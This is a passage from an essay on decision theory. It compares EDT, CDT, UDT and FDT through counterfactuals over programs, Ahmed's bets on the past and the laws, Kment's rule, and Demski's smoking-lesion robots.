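| The code is different and so is the history behind it | 0.69 and 0.03 | Abstain |

Another commenter objected that if something caused the agent to have its code, a different program would need a different cause, and said that nobody had addressed this. Pearl's method addresses it by stipulating that the edit to the code has no cause within the model. The modeller must then decide where to break the causal chain, and for UDT the timing matters. To take one box in Newcomb's problem, an agent must imagine that the edit came before the predictor read the code, and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, it must imagine that the edit came after the lesion had finished shaping the code. An edit between those two points gives both of the popular answers,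 but the instruction to change as little code as possible doesn't determine the timing.

Copies raise a similar difficulty. If two machines received the same program separately, editing it on one doesn't change it on the other, so an agent that reasoned this way would ignore its own copy. To account for its copy, the agent has to edit the program everywhere the program runs, so it must first decide what counts as the same program.

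Taylor conceded that nothing picks out a unique alternative program. She said that the choice of program usually makes no difference, and that one can sometimes consider a family of programs. Another reader saw the same freedom in ordinary counterfactuals. To suppose that a broken vase had not broken, you have to delete the facts that imply it broke, and there may be several ways to do so. He was happy to let the designer choose among them. In the lesion problem, however, that choice determines whether the agent smokes.

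*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) also tries to avoid the usual counterfactuals. It describes the standard definition of FDT as opaque and reformulates the theory as a search over programs. Comparing programs avoids the contradiction, since each program returns what it actually returns, but one still has to decide which other facts change along with the program.

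### The same question about the past

Philosophers have a similar problem with physics in place of source code. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the world at any past time together fix what everyone does. If you had acted differently, either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, you can't vary the choice while holding both the past and the laws fixed.

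David Lewis's account of counterfactuals holds the past fixed and allows a "small miracle", a brief violation of the usual laws. In the nearest world where you raise your hand, everything matches the real world until just before you raise it. Then perhaps one extra neuron fires, and the usual laws apply again. Causal decision theorists often rely on this account because they want to hold fixed whatever the act does not cause.

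Arif Ahmed turns this against them in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes that the past determines everything she does, but that she can still sensibly ask what to do. Let P say that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. Billie offers her two bets on P, and she accepts one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it:

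| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the distant past, so a CDT agent in her place gives P the same probability, p, for both acts. Raising is worth 10p − (1 − p) and lowering is worth p − 10(1 − p), so CDT recommends raising, which is better by $9 whatever p is. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1, so EDT recommends lowering.

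A causal theorist might exclude the two impossible outcomes, in which Suzie wins $10 or loses $10. Ahmed answers that CDT itself gives them weight, because it evaluates acts by what would happen if she acted differently while the past stayed the same. The Coin Flip Creation problem has two similar impossible outcomes. Ahmed also doesn't think that causal theorists can avoid the problem by denying determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and a fact about the past has a probability of 20% given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% given that she lowers it. If the fact holds, raising wins $3 and lowering wins $1. If it doesn't, raising loses $1 and lowering loses $3. Raising then loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents, but CDT still recommends raising.

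Some people accept two-boxing even with a perfect predictor. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked about Suzie's bet, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower their hand. But if the payoff depends on the ancient past, Schwarz thinks the case is Newcomb's problem with the past as the predictor, and he leans towards raising. His *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that if Billie instead settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on what Suzie does now, so she should lower it under CDT too.

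If Schwarz's comparison is right, a UDT agent should lower its hand. Suppose Suzie is a program, S. Calculating whether P is true would require running the laws forward from the ancient state, which eventually includes running S. If the agent supposes that S returns "lower", then under that supposition P is true and the agent wins $1. The agent doesn't have to imagine a different past or a broken law, but it does have to imagine S returning something it may not return, which is the supposition Taylor wanted to avoid.

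### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other case, which Schwarz finds more troubling, is a bet on the laws themselves. You have good evidence for a deterministic theory L, must say whether it is true, and care only about being right. Denying L always looks at least as good as affirming it, however strong the evidence for L is, even though it seems obvious that you should affirm it. Suppose L is true and you affirm it. If you had denied it with the same past, the laws would have been broken, so L would have been false and your denial correct. Suppose instead that L is true and you deny it. If you had affirmed it with the same past, L would again have been false, and your affirmation wrong.

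Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a causal theorist cannot solve this by finding a better kind of supposition. He compares the bet on the laws with a version of Newcomb's problem about the past. In the bet, you raise your hand to endorse a deterministic theory D and leave it down to deny D. In the Newcomb problem, you would slightly prefer not to raise your hand, but you very much want H to be true, where H says that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, implies that you raise it. A causal theorist wants you to raise your hand in the first problem but not in the second.

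Consider any theory that scores an act by its expected value on the supposition that you perform it. The proof is short:

1. To leave your hand down in the second problem however much you care about H, you must think H at least as likely if you leave it down as if you raise it.
2. If you leave your hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So if you leave it down, D is at least as likely to be false as H is to be true.
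3. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. So if you raise it, H is at least as likely to be true as D is.
4. Together, these imply that denying D is at least as likely to be correct as endorsing it, so the theory cannot require you to endorse D.

The second and third steps assume that you never suppose anything impossible. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren propose two repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), one of which drops this assumption by allowing worlds where you act differently even though the past and the laws are unchanged. Such worlds closely resemble logical counterfactuals. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past be slightly different, as Taylor does when she traces different code back to a different history. McNamara argues in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (2024) that what would have happened depends on context,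 and that causal theorists have paid too little attention to this.

The options for physics and for programs match fairly well:

| What gives way | If a person had acted differently | If a program had returned something else |
|---|---|---|
| Something local | A small miracle just before the act | One altered line of code |
| The history | A different past | Different code with a different origin |
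| Consistency | The same past and laws, but a different act | The same code, but a different output |

### Kment's rule

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment defends a rule that sometimes agrees with EDT and sometimes with CDT. He thinks an agent should hold fixed the facts that its decision does not causally affect, and assess each option on the assumption that these "unaffected facts" leave that option possible. The unaffected facts include the laws of nature and, if nothing causes its own past, all of history up to the decision.

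In a deterministic world, the unaffected facts leave only one option possible. To assume that they allow you to smoke is therefore to assume that you will smoke, and the rule gives the same result as EDT. If the unaffected facts leave every option open, the assumption tells you nothing new, and the rule gives the same result as CDT. If you are unsure which kind of situation you are in, the score of an option A is

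d × (EDT score of A) + (1 − d) × (CDT score of A)

where d is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A, given that they leave A possible. The EDT score assumes that they do settle it, and the CDT score assumes that they don't.

Under the rule, Suzie should lower her hand. She is certain that P is true if she lowers it and false if she raises it, and because this link depends on the past and the laws, she should take it into account when considering either act. In Newcomb's problem, the recommended choice depends on the agent's view of determinism. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the box is equally likely to be full or empty, an agent who is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. The values are $500,000 and $501,000 if she is certain that those facts don't settle it.

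Kment discusses the awkward jump between these figures. If the past makes one act 99.99% likely but leaves a real chance of the other, the second pair of scores still applies. The first pair replaces it only when the last 0.01% disappears. Kment replies that the probability of a full box, assuming that one-boxing is possible, also changes suddenly at that point, from 0.5 to 0.99, so the scores should change too. That explains the jump, but it justifies it only if you already accept the rule. FDT's scores can rise gradually as a predictor improves, so MacAskill's complaint about sharp lines applies more strongly to Kment's rule than to FDT.

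### A determinist with a cigarette

Kment does not discuss the smoking lesion, but his rule applies to it. The lesion is an unaffected fact, since smoking doesn't cause it. A smoker who knows nothing about her own motives, and is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, should reason as an EDT agent and abstain. If she is certain that they leave her choice open, she should smoke.

Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and that the lesion and smoking are just as common either way. Among 1,000 people like her, the unaffected facts settle what 500 will do, and 130 of those 500 smoke. Smoking is possible for these 130 and for the 500 whose choice is open, so d for smoking is 130/630, or about 0.21. Abstaining is possible for the other 370 and for the same 500, so d for abstaining is 370/870, or about 0.43.

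| Probability that the unaffected facts settle her choice | Smoke | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −20 | Smoke |
| 0.5 | −20 | −13 | Abstain |
| 1 | −59 | −3 | Abstain |

Under Kment's rule, a smoker should abstain once her probability for determinism exceeds about 0.32, so even moderate sympathy for determinism is enough. This is hard to believe. Smoking does her no harm whether or not determinism is true, so her views on physics should not affect her decision. The rule gets Suzie's bet right because the past and the laws guarantee the link between her act and P. The link between smoking and the lesion is only statistical, but once the smoker believes that something settles her choice, she relies on that link under the rule, just as an EDT agent would.

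Self-knowledge can help any EDT agent. Suppose a program knows it will run exactly as written. Someone wrote its code before it made its decision, so the decision doesn't affect the code, and the code and input together determine the output. The program should therefore reason as an EDT agent that knows its own code. If it hasn't worked out its output, and the code screens off its choice from the lesion, it smokes in the smoking lesion problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as a UDT agent does.

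Kment's account doesn't strictly allow this. It describes beliefs as probabilities over possible worlds, so a program certain of its code would also be certain of its output, and under the rule it would have to assess the other output on an assumption with probability zero. Applying the rule to such a program requires adding the logical uncertainty that UDT relies on. A program that hasn't read its code doesn't face this difficulty, because as far as it knows, its code might return either output. But it also has nothing to screen off the lesion, so under Kment's rule it takes one box and does not smoke.

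## Agents that do not know their own program

An agent that has read its code, but not yet worked out its output, can smoke under EDT because its choice tells it nothing new about the lesion. In 2017, Abram Demski designed a lesion problem for agents without this self-knowledge, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. (A steelman is the strongest version of somebody else's argument.)

Demski wanted to know whether decision theory needs causal reasoning at all. He thought the original smoking lesion could not settle this, because a population of EDT agents would not produce its statistics. XOR blackmail works on an ordinary EDT agent, but not on one that chooses its policy in advance. He therefore suspected that "updateless EDT" could handle every known example. He uses "updateless" in a narrow sense, for an EDT or CDT agent that is asked to choose a policy as soon as it is born. He designed his new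 problem so that CDT would solve it and updateless EDT would not.

### Robots that cannot look up what they want

A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost something. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they cannot see the list and do not know which kind they are.

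In Demski's design, a robot chooses by a utility function it does not know. Its epistemic module holds its beliefs about the world and has no information about the utility function. Its decision module combines these beliefs with the utility function to score each act. The epistemic module can't observe the decision module at work, which rules out the tickle defence and means the robot can learn about its utility function only from its own actions.

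A robot therefore scores its acts with its own payoffs, but has to allow for both fates:

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

In fact, the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot, so half of these outcomes never happen.

### How often the robots smoke

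Suppose all the robots follow EDT, and each also smokes at random with a small probability e, so that smoking never has zero probability. If smoke-lovers smoked only at this rate, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. Smoke-lovers would score smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so they would start smoking. But if they always smoked, a robot that smoked would be almost certain to be a smoke-lover. They would then score smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so they would stop. They settle at a rate between these extremes, where the two acts have the same score.

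Let n be the share of smoke-lovers, and suppose they smoke at the rate k × e while the others smoke at the rate e. Then

P(destroyed | smoke) = kn / (kn + 1 − n)

P(destroyed | abstain) ≈ n

The second line is approximate because a few robots do smoke. A smoke-lover is indifferent when 10 − 100 × P(destroyed | smoke) = −100n. Smoking must therefore raise the probability of destruction by exactly 0.10, which is also EDT's threshold in the original lesion problem with these payoffs. Solving for k gives

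k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

With equal numbers of each kind, k is 1.5, so three smoke-lovers smoke for every two other robots that do. P(destroyed | smoke) is 0.6, and a smoke-lover scores both smoking and not smoking at −50. The other robots score smoking at −61, so they smoke only by accident.

The formula holds while n is below 0.9. Above that, even an abstainer has good reason to expect the hunter, and smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n. A commenter on Demski's post derived both results and checked them with a simulation. A CDT robot always gives destruction the probability n, so a smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes whatever the mix:

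| Share of smoke-lovers | Rate at which EDT smoke-lovers smoke | EDT score of either act | CDT score of smoking | CDT score of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25e | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5e | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 2.25e | −80 | −70 | −80 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | −90 | −85 | −95 |

With equal numbers, nearly every EDT smoke-lover gives up its cigarette and meets the hunter anyway, scoring −100 instead of the −90 it would have got under CDT. All the robots follow EDT and know how the others choose, so the objection that the study describes people who decide differently doesn't apply here.

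Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he thought it was a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a reasonable model of how little people know about their own values. A smoke-lover that could read its own code would see the +10 and smoke under either theory, so the problem is not a counterexample to Dai's UDT, whose agent knows its code. It does show how much UDT's answer depends on that knowledge if the agent conditions on its own output.

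### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Demski claims that updateless reasoning does not help the EDT robots. In XOR blackmail, the agent can go back to what it knew before the letter arrived, but the robots have received no letter, so they have no less-informed position to go back to. A smoke-lover that adopts a policy of smoking chooses it with the same utility function it would use to choose a single cigarette, so choosing the policy is the same bad news as choosing the cigarette.

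One commenter thought this depended on what a policy may contain. If it is a self-contained program, Demski is right. But if the program may consult the robot's utility function when it runs, both kinds of robot could replace themselves with CDT agents that do so. There are four ways for such a program to respond. Suppose a designer who cares equally about every robot picks one of them for the whole factory, with equal numbers of each kind:

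| If the robot is a smoke-lover | If it is not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Abstain | −45 |
| Smoke | Smoke | −45.5 |
| Abstain | Abstain | −50 |
| Abstain | Smoke | −50.5 |

The designer should let each robot do what it likes. Every robot gets the same program, so the designer's choice of program is no evidence about which robots are on the list, and EDT and CDT give the same result.

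The robots, however, have to choose for themselves. A reply to the commenter pointed out that a robot that dislikes smoking would not want this program. It doesn't know that it dislikes smoking, so it thinks the program might find a taste for cigarettes and smoke. At even odds, it scores the program at −50.5 and abstaining at −50. A robot that loves smoking has the opposite complaint, scoring the program at −45 and a program that always smokes at −40. The robot that dislikes smoking would prefer to write that dislike into its successor by hand, but doing so would be evidence of what it wants, and the original difficulty would return. The commenter accepted this and added that a robot that had not permanently committed itself would not trust its future self.

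Demski's claim therefore still holds, but the obstacle is fairly specific to problems where the agents have different goals. Two copies of a UDT1.1 agent can agree on a policy because they rank policies by the same goals. The robots' goals differ, so there is no single ranking of policies before a robot has its utility function, unless someone outside the problem supplies one.

### What the agent does next and what kind of agent it is

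Choosing a whole policy can even make an EDT agent's mistake worse. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT to agents that act more than once. The agent can condition on its next act alone, or on everything it would do for the rest of its life, including in situations that never arise. They describe the difference as "what I do next" versus "the kind of agent I am". CDT has only one extension, because a CDT agent never treats its own acts as evidence.

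They test these versions on the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people pet a kitten, compared with 20% of uninfected people. Petting adds 1 to an agent's utility and infection subtracts 10. If whether to pet the kitten is the only decision, an EDT agent scores petting at −7 and not petting at −2. A CDT agent scores them at −4 and −5.

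In the longer version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If the agent skips the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy, but when infected it meets one only 20% of the time and otherwise falls ill immediately. Neither kind of EDT agent would pet the kitten.

An agent that conditions only on its next act learns nothing about the parasite from skipping the doctor. It assigns a 40% chance to falling ill at once. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, its probability of infection drops to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so it pays the doctor.

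An agent that conditions on its policy knows that it would leave a kitten alone, and it already counts this as evidence of health before it meets one. The probability it assigns to being infected falls from 0.5 to 11/31, about 0.35. Skipping the doctor is now worth −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

| How the agent scores its options | See the doctor | Skip the doctor | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
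| EDT, conditioning on the next act | −4 | −4.3 | Sees the doctor |
| EDT, conditioning on the policy | −4 | −3.5 | Skips the doctor |
| CDT | −4 | −4.4 | Sees the doctor |

If everyone adopted the policy of skipping the doctor and ignoring kittens, half would still have the parasite, and they would lose 5 on average. Like Demski's robots, these agents cannot see a state that contains information about themselves. Conditioning on the policy gives them more false reassurance because they treat more of their own behaviour as evidence.

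This still differs considerably from UDT, because Everitt and colleagues require each agent's plan to be one it will carry out when the time comes. They consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent that conditions on its policy values looking and then taking one box at $990,000. But it knows that it would take both boxes once it had seen the money, so it refuses to look. A UDT agent would stick to its policy, so it could look safely.

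The paper also identifies a difficulty for CDT. A CDT agent may choose differently if the modeller moves uncertainty out of the hidden state and treats it as chance, even if the probability of every act and observation stays the same. The EDT agents' scores do not change. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. Dai's formula leaves open a similar question about the starting data.

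### The same ignorance turned against CDT

Another commenter doubted that the robot example is decisive against EDT, because one can change the payoffs so that CDT does badly. In this version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 but later causes an illness worth -100, so a smoke-lover should smoke only if the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. The other robots always lose 100 by smoking. Abstaining is worth 0 to everyone, and the hunter still destroys all and only the smoke-lovers.

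A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself an even chance of being on the list, so it scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would have any reason to smoke. It correctly concludes that if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter must be coming, so it scores smoking at about +10 and smokes.

The EDT robot's success depends on what the other smoke-lovers do. If all the robots sometimes smoke at random, and smoke-lovers do so no more often than the rest, smoking is no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and the EDT robot also scores smoking at −40. To choose smoking, it must be at least 90% sure that a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each kind, this requires smoke-lovers to already be smoking at least nine times as often as the others. EDT therefore has two stable outcomes,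 one in which smoke-lovers smoke and one in which they abstain, and the commenter described only the first, which is the better one.

The commenter's diagnosis applies to both problems. An EDT smoke-lover scores an act a as

P(lover | a) × U₁(a, destroyed) + P(other | a) × U₁(a, not destroyed)

where U₁ is a smoke-lover's utility function. The probabilities belong to an agent that doesn't know what it wants, but both utilities belong to one that does. An agent that was consistently ignorant would put the other robots' utility function, U₂, in the second term. Both kinds of robot would then calculate the same scores and make the same choice, so the choice would reveal nothing about either kind.

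With this correction, EDT and CDT agree. In Demski's problem, every robot scores smoking at −45.5 and abstaining at −50, so they all smoke, including those that dislike it. In the commenter's problem, smoking scores −45 and abstaining 0, so they all abstain. The correction removes the puzzle, but it also stops the robots from acting on their own tastes. It also makes one doubt that we can learn much about agents in general from these robots, because the trouble starts with a sum that few people would think to write down.

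A defender of CDT retold the commenter's example as a story about a magic sword. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. A good person who takes the sword will do heroic deeds, while an evil person who takes it will itch terribly for life. The payoffs are nearly the same as before, and somebody who thinks she may well be evil seems wise to leave the sword alone, even if she is good. A real person might notice a warm feeling when she imagined wielding the sword and conclude that she was good. The defender objected that this relies on evidence the problem does not supply.

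The story doesn't show that EDT is mistaken, though it makes CDT's caution look sensible. If evil people never choose to take the sword, a person who does choose it can infer from the description of the problem that she is good, without relying on any warm feeling. Neither theory does better across the two examples, since a smoke-lover loses 10 by following EDT in Demski's problem and 10 by following CDT in the commenter's.

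### Demski's gain rule

Demski called the commenter's case an excellent example and looked for a rule that would handle both. He wanted an agent to use its act as evidence about its utility function without imagining that it could change its utility function by acting. His tentative rule compares each act with the other one under the beliefs that the first act would justify:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, but doing the other act)

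In the second term, the agent updates on choosing a, keeps the resulting probability of being a smoke-lover, and then imagines switching. It chooses the act with the larger gain.

In the original robot problem, a smoke-lover that smokes is probably on the list, but it would still be on the list if it abstained instead. Smoking therefore has a gain of +10. By the same reasoning, abstaining has a gain of −10, so the smoke-lover smokes.

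Demski thought the rule also recommended smoking in the commenter's version, with a gain of +10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. The commenter found an error in the second figure. The gain from abstaining is

90 − 100 × P(lover | abstain)

which is more than 10 unless the probability is at least 0.8. With equal numbers of each kind, it is at most 0.5, so abstaining has a gain of at least 40 and the smoke-lover abstains. Demski conceded that his rule achieved less than he had thought. He had already said that it seemed too ad hoc to be right. The commenter saw a likeness to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's "Benchmark Theory" and suspected that such rules could lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

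The rule also reminded Demski of Jeffrey's suggestion that a rational agent should choose an act it would still prefer after updating on the fact that it was probably about to do so. Philosophers call such an act *ratifiable*.

### When the two theories agree

In the comments on the robots, readers also asked how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different acts. One reader claimed that updateless EDT and updateless CDT are the same for any agent that knows its internal state just before it applies its decision theory. Demski found this plausible but not obvious, since nobody knows what causal graphs for logical uncertainty look like.

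The same reader offered a more ordinary case in which EDT seemed to fail. An agent is considering a mission with an even chance of success, worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. By giving up 10, the agent can do a calculation that will change the probability of success to either 1% or 99%. Calculating first is worth 34.5, and trying without calculating is worth −450. The reader argued that an EDT agent that always calculated would associate trying with a 99% chance of success, and so be tempted to skip the calculation. The reply was that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it has not done the calculation yet. The reader conceded that the example had confused an act with a computation, but thought it still showed roughly how bad a design would have to be.

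Later in 2017, Demski set out conditions under which the two theories must agree. He gives an EDT agent and a CDT agent the same causal graph and lets each choose a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to every act. There are three conditions:

1. Every act has at least a small probability.
2. The agent knows its mixed strategy when it scores the acts.
3. The mixed strategy is the only direct cause of the act.

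Under these conditions, the agent's mixed strategy screens off its act from any hidden cause, just as the code does for an agent that has read it. The formulas of EDT and CDT therefore contain the same probabilities. An agent needs much less self-knowledge to know its mixed strategy than to know its code.

The robots fail the second condition. Suppose a smoke-lover learned its own probability of smoking, but not its utility function. Whatever probability r it then gave to being on the list, smoking would score 10 − 100r and abstaining would score −100r, so it would smoke. A robot in Demski's equilibrium could also work out which kind it was from its probability of smoking, because smoke-lovers there smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots.

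The self-knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent's beliefs about its strategy are close to the truth, and its choice varies smoothly with its beliefs, its act can provide only a little evidence, and the difference between the two theories shrinks as the beliefs become more accurate. Demski thinks an agent could easily acquire such beliefs by reading its code or from long experience of its own behavior.

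The third condition is harder to accept, as Demski acknowledges in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018). It fails if the lesion can bias the random number that selects an act from a mixed strategy. He had argued earlier that a CDT agent in such a world would get its causal graph wrong, because its experiments to learn about causes would not be truly random. He did not think this reply was very strong, since few agents randomize their choices and the condition requires an absurd degree of trust in the randomization.

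He therefore sketched a version that replaces the lottery with the agent's own estimate of what it will do. Suppose Alice is playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who predicts her fairly well. If she leans towards rock, she starts to expect her opponent to play paper, so she shifts to scissors, which gives her a reason to shift again. She ends up uncertain about her own move without tossing a coin.

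As with Eells's defence, the agreement is a problem for one-boxers, since an EDT agent that meets all three conditions smokes but also takes both boxes. Demski concludes that Newcomb's problem calls for updateless reasoning rather than better counterfactuals. An updateless agent can still one-box because it chooses its policy before it has this knowledge of what it will do.

### Whether the verdict on the robots is a reason

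Demski presents the robots' case as one that EDT gets wrong, because smoking does not raise a robot's chances of being destroyed. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), which links to Demski's post, Anthony DiGiovanni questions arguments that start from a verdict about a case. He shares the common intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but he denies that the intuition is a reason to smoke. In his view, to say that one should smoke is just to claim that there are good reasons to smoke, so the intuition can help us find those reasons but can't replace them.

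DiGiovanni thinks this intuition comes from the idea that an agent should not choose acts merely to receive good news, which he calls "managing the news". But he also thinks an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself because the copy is certain to do the same, and that sounds like managing the news too. FDT's defenders answer that the agent is its algorithm, and so acts wherever the algorithm runs. DiGiovanni says he seems to be just a human, and he wants independent grounds for this view of what an agent is. He objects to adopting it only because it gives the preferred answer about copies.

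DiGiovanni would give an intuition about decision theory little weight once a person has looked hard for the reasons behind it. A defender of intuitions could say that they track good reasons nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that this would be persuasive if people had often checked their intuitions against the right answers, as a forecaster can, but decision theory offers little feedback of that kind.

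For the robots, DiGiovanni's method requires a reason why smoking is the better choice, beyond its seeming so. CDT smoke-lovers end up with −90 and most EDT smoke-lovers with −100, but DiGiovanni does not accept that one can choose a decision theory just by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what performing well under uncertainty means. Smoke-lovers do better under CDT if you compare a factory of CDT robots with a factory of EDT robots. But an EDT smoke-lover compares robots within its own factory. By its own values, those that smoke and those that abstain do equally well on average, so it sees no loss in abstaining. To call its choice a mistake, one has to explain why the comparison between factories is the one that matters. A causal theorist's explanation is that no robot's smoking affects the hunter's list.
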